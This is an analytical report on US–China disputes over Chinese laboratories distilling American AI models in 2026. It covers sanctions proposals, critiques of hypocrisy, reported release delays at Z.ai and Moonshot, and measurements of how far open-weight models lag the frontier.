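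No court has clearly settled whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). IAPS wants Congress to settle part of the question by treating companies that the government identifies under H.R. 8283 as having taken part in significant trade secret theft. This would help make sanctions available under a 2022 intellectual property law. It would also let officials punish a company for trade secret theft without first proving in court that a secret existed.

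### The case for sanctions

Just Security argues that providers' defences make copying more expensive but still worthwhile, because a laboratory that loses an account can buy another. It argues that only the government can impose a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit. Even at list price, Alibaba's largest campaign would have cost less than $30 million, while losing access to US technology could cost the company far more.

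Just Security proposes that the government escalate in phases. It would first put the responsible laboratories on the Entity List. It could then create a sanctions programme under the president's emergency economic powers and add companies to the military lists, which affect investment and defence contracts. In the last phase, it would fully block a laboratory's property and payments and act against its resellers. At each phase, a laboratory might avoid the next by giving up its accounts and making verifiable commitments.

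This depends on knowing whether a laboratory has stopped distilling, and a drop in the distillation traffic that providers detect would not prove that it has.

IAPS and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, also connect distillation to export controls, arguing that it lets China get around chip restrictions by taking capabilities from US models instead of paying to develop them. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, but copied answers cannot replace most of pre-training, which took nearly all the computing in DeepSeek's published figure for V3. Distillation therefore gets around the controls only partly.

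IAPS proposes going further than the House bill by barring federal agencies from using models made by the companies the bill covers, except for national security and research. This would cost US companies little and deny the laboratories some customers, though probably not many.

### Books, rivals and bystanders

Critics have little sympathy for companies that trained their own models on other people's work. Johnson notes that US laboratories built their models largely by collecting text from the internet, and that they face several lawsuits for allegedly doing so without consent or payment. After Anthropic's announcement in February, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, asked how the Chinese laboratories dared to "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

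The Fudan analysis cites a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic over roughly 7 million pirated books. In June 2025, a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but let the claims about the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

That case supports the charge of hypocrisy, but it also suggests that how a company acquires its training data can matter more than the training itself. On that reasoning, Alibaba's fake accounts are a bigger problem than its use of Claude's text. The authors also had a remedy against Anthropic in an American court, but Anthropic would struggle to get one against Alibaba. None of this answers the broader moral complaint of writers and programmers, who would gain nothing from sanctions on Alibaba.

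A related objection is that the accusers profit from restrictions on cheaper competitors. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, its largest model, when it launched a preview in April 2026. Fudan's analysts think US companies want the government to protect their returns on huge investments. Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for chip export controls. A commercial motive is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it does not make the accounts less fraudulent. Just Security responds that the assessment in H.R. 8283 would replace a debate based on companies' disclosures with government findings. This would work only if officials did more than repeat what the companies told them.

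Sanctions would also burden American bystanders. If a laboratory went on the Entity List, US cloud companies and model platforms would have to screen customers for links to it. Blocking sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for US companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The coding company Cursor, for example, admitted that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after a developer noticed a model name beginning with "kimi" in its software's responses. In April, two House committee chairmen opened an inquiry into US products that use Chinese models and wrote to Cursor's parent company, Anysphere.

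Just Security accepts these concerns and recommends licences for permitted uses and time to wind down contracts. Those measures would help Cursor keep operating while it changed models. They would also weaken the sanctions, because a general permission to use a laboratory's published weights would preserve some of the influence the laboratory gains by releasing them.

### Beijing's position

Besides the Commerce Ministry's public denials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November.

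The Fudan analysis, an academic view rather than an official one, cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open chatbots trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Few people called that theft, but both teams published what they had done, and Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing models. The analysis also presents Cursor as an American company distilling a Chinese model. That comparison is weak because Cursor further trained weights that Moonshot had published.

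The US government accepts that distillation is a normal technique. Kratsios endorsed legitimate distillation in NSTM-4, and the September advisory also calls it legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The argument that everyone distils therefore works better against the broad definition in H.R. 8283 than against the complaint about false accounts.

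China can also retaliate against sanctions. After the Defense Department expanded its list of Chinese military companies in June, China's Commerce Ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten US companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names the drone maker Red Cat and the rare-earth producer MP Materials among them. Sanctions on Alibaba or DeepSeek could bring a similar response, although that dispute was not about distillation.

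Analysts at Fudan University argue that the US government overstates how much China gains from distillation. They credit DeepSeek's progress to its own work on model architecture and efficiency, which a student model cannot learn from a teacher's text. But they predict that a crackdown could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and leave Chinese laboratories short of high-quality synthetic data. In the longer run, they expect it to push those laboratories to develop more of their own methods.

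## The autumn 2026 crackdown as a test of dependence

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same story, as carried by AsiaOne, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

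The agencies and the official made different claims, because a company could build its strategy around copying and still gain little from it. "Main reason" is also hard to define, because a model needs chips, data and good engineers, and would fail without any one of them. A clearer question is how many months later a Chinese laboratory would release an equally good model if it couldn't copy. US companies made copying harder in autumn 2026, so release dates should provide part of the answer.

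### Two late flagships

On 26 November, Reuters described the first effects. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not, according to The Business Times. One of them partly blamed the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US limits on overseas computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

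*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Reuters' sources also said that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. But that forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, so it is not evidence about distillation.

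The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* blames both the US government and American AI companies. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, the article also reported that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Cornelißen notes that all these details come from insiders.

The insiders are anonymous, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters. Insiders know more about a late project than anyone else, but they may prefer to blame foreign restrictions rather than a bad training run. A large increase in model size can also delay a project by itself, and GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai used for GLM-5.4, the stopgap it released on 23 November.

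If the insiders are right, safeguards explain part of the delay from November to the end of December, perhaps a few weeks. Lost computing could delay Z.ai by three months or more and Moonshot by at least six. This suggests that both companies depend more on foreign chips than on copied text. However, this compares a worst-case forecast for lost computing with a delay that occurred while copying continued. Nobody Reuters quoted estimated the effect of ending distillation completely.

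### Chips and copying at the same time

US companies tightened their defences first, with Anthropic introducing preserved thinking at the start of September. The rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November and gave data centres already over its limit until February to comply, so it can explain little of Z.ai's failure to release GLM-5.5 in November.

Chinese laboratories may have begun losing access to computing power earlier, though, after the Commerce Department's reminder to exporters in May. By late November, Asian data centres were sounding out US clients to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reported, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October.

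Copied text can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Without an American model's solution to a hard problem, a developer's own model has to find one by trial and error, which uses more chips.

A laboratory that loses both inputs may therefore suffer more than the two separate losses would suggest. For example, a model that takes six months to develop might take seven without copying, eight with half the chips, and ten with half the chips and no copying. The separate delays add up to three months, but the combined delay is four, and the extra month can't be attributed to either loss alone.

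Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two.

| Evidence | If lost copying is the main cause | If lost computing is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slowdown | September or October 2026 | After 19 November, and worse after February 2027 |
| Laboratories affected | Those that copied most, even if they own their chips | Those that rent most abroad, even if they never copied |
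| Skills affected | Mainly agent work and writing, which programs can't easily grade | All skills, including mathematics |
| Stage of training affected | Fine-tuning and preparing tasks | Pre-training and long reinforcement learning runs |

Z.ai and Moonshot already allow a rough comparison. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, while Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models. The rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more, so Z.ai's delay is better evidence that safeguards matter. ByteDance would be a useful third case because, if it has kept to its reported ban on distilling rivals' models, a chip shortage can slow it down but stronger safeguards cannot.

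The laboratories themselves could get the clearest answer by repeating only the later stages of training, with and without the copied text. But a company accused of covert copying has little reason to publish the result.

Moonshot's switch to new teacher models makes the autumn an even weaker test of dependence. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of model ability, compared with 169 for the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A copier who moved from Claude to Gemini might therefore lose very little. The switch does suggest that Moonshot still finds copying worthwhile.

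### The models that arrived on time

On 23 October, six weeks after the joint advisory, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison calls this the highest standing an open-weight model has ever had against the frontier.

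However, K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, not a new flagship. Moonshot credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, which it ran on hundreds of kinds of task at once (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That fits the view that distillation is only one factor, although reinforcement learning can also use tasks and grades from another company's model.

Moonshot could also still train on exchanges it had already saved, since closing an account does not delete saved copies. These lose their usefulness only gradually, as better teacher models appear and the student model improves beyond what the old examples can teach it. A crackdown that began in September might therefore mainly affect models released in 2027.

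### What Reuters found in 300 documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for the November story on how widely Chinese organisations distil US models. According to AsiaOne, the records show the practice moving from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Researchers use US models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies have developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training.

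The published examples become more ambitious over time. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. By February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan was using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems, then training a smaller model to organise such work.

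These examples are good evidence that distillation is common and openly discussed in China, but weaker evidence that the leading laboratories depend on it. Reuters selected documents about distillation, so the review can't show what share of Chinese AI projects use it. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, and 10,750 examples are very few compared with the roughly 3.8 million sessions that Alibaba may have collected from Claude in 2026. A company running a covert campaign would be unlikely to describe it in a paper or a patent.

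The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies published a policy package for manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. A factory could follow that advice by distilling DeepSeek's open models, whose licence permits it.

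Researchers outside the companies have also questioned how much distillation contributes to a laboratory's progress. Nathan Lambert argues that text from another model cannot replace most of a laboratory's own reinforcement learning, and Fudan University's analysts attribute DeepSeek's progress to its architecture and efficiency. Both arguments are convincing for the original R1, but less so for models trained after the much larger campaigns of 2026, whose effect no outsider has measured. The Fudan analysts also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

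### How far behind?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

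Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, so the company was only 52 days behind, counting from the launch. But US laboratories may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private.

This gap would widen to about ten months if no better open-weight model appeared before Kimi K4 in mid-2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and attributes it to both chip limits and the distillation crackdown.

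The gap is different on other measures. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026 on its general index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap in cybersecurity was larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in October. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

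UK AISI has measured the hacking gap before and after the crackdown. In July, it estimated the gap at four to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the gap has "broadly held". On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, five months before Kimi's weights. K3.1 Pro's base is older than the crackdown, so this result shows only that there was no immediate effect.

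*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares 17 benchmarks. It puts the gap at four to six months on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

| What the measure covers | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Early 2026 | 4 months |
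| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Hacking tests (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months, little changed by December |

If copying were the main reason the gap narrowed, the gap should have shrunk as the campaigns grew. Raschka's figures partly fit this. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro 64. But according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic began publishing counts of copied exchanges.

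Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, closer than either R1 or K3. Meta had enormous computing resources of its own, so a laboratory can evidently get near the frontier without a covert campaign. But plenty of computing does not guarantee a small gap. Amazon has it too, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind when Amazon published the weights in December 2026.

About 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones. Copying could help explain this, but so could efficient engineering or the relative ease of following a method that someone else has already shown to work. The 10% figure also understates the computing power Chinese companies use, because it leaves out the chips they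 rent in other countries.

### Level on tests, behind at work

Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 performed comparably to the best US models, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But K3 scored less than half as high as the most capable US models on the British and American governments' exploit-writing test. A student model can do well on some tasks and badly on others because its training covers only the questions the copier thought to ask the teacher model.

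Suppose 80% of real tasks resemble the copier's requests and 20% do not. The teacher succeeds at 90% of both kinds. The student succeeds at 88% of the familiar tasks and 50% of the others. A benchmark made up of familiar tasks would show a gap of 2 points, but in real work the student's success rate would be

0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 50 = 80.4%

which is almost 10 points below the teacher's. Laboratories also tend to collect training data that resembles well-known public tests, which may be one reason the gap is larger on private ones.

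Long tasks expose another weakness. The teacher's transcripts teach a student to recover from the teacher's mistakes, but the student makes different ones. Suppose both models take a wrong step 1% of the time, and the teacher always recovers by the next step while the student never does. Over a 50-step task, the teacher spends an average of 0.5 steps off course. The student spends

Σ (1 − 0.99^t) ≈ 10.9 steps

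where t runs from 1 to 50. On a test with one step per question, both would score 99%. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the student practises on its own attempts, mistakes included.

Epoch AI's researchers saw this kind of difference when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt per task. Bogaart and colleagues report that in another Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A program can check whether an exploit works, so this skill is easier to train by reinforcement learning than drafting an article.

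### Could a copier take the lead?

A student model that imitates its teacher perfectly can only be as good as the teacher. But a student can beat its teacher's average by training only on the teacher's correct answers, or by learning each skill from whichever model is best at it. One that learned programming from Claude and mathematics from GPT might score higher overall than either. To train a student to solve problems that none of its teachers can, a laboratory has to do its own research, using another source of correct answers such as reinforcement learning with a reliable checker.

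A laboratory also cannot copy a model before its release, so it cannot copy the stronger models that US companies keep to themselves. Raschka's dates imply that Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks later. A laboratory that needed that long to collect transcripts, train on them and test the result would match Fable 5 on the day Fable 5.1 came out.

The June date also affects the dispute over Kimi K3. If Fable 5 was available then, Moonshot had about five weeks before K3's launch, not the two its employee claimed. The extra time makes late fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers more plausible.

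Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Many customers may not mind, since a slightly older ability at a much lower price is often the better purchase. Copying could also help a laboratory take the lead indirectly. If it learns its rivals' existing skills from their transcripts, it can spend more of its scarce chips on untried ideas, though it would move ahead only if one of them worked.
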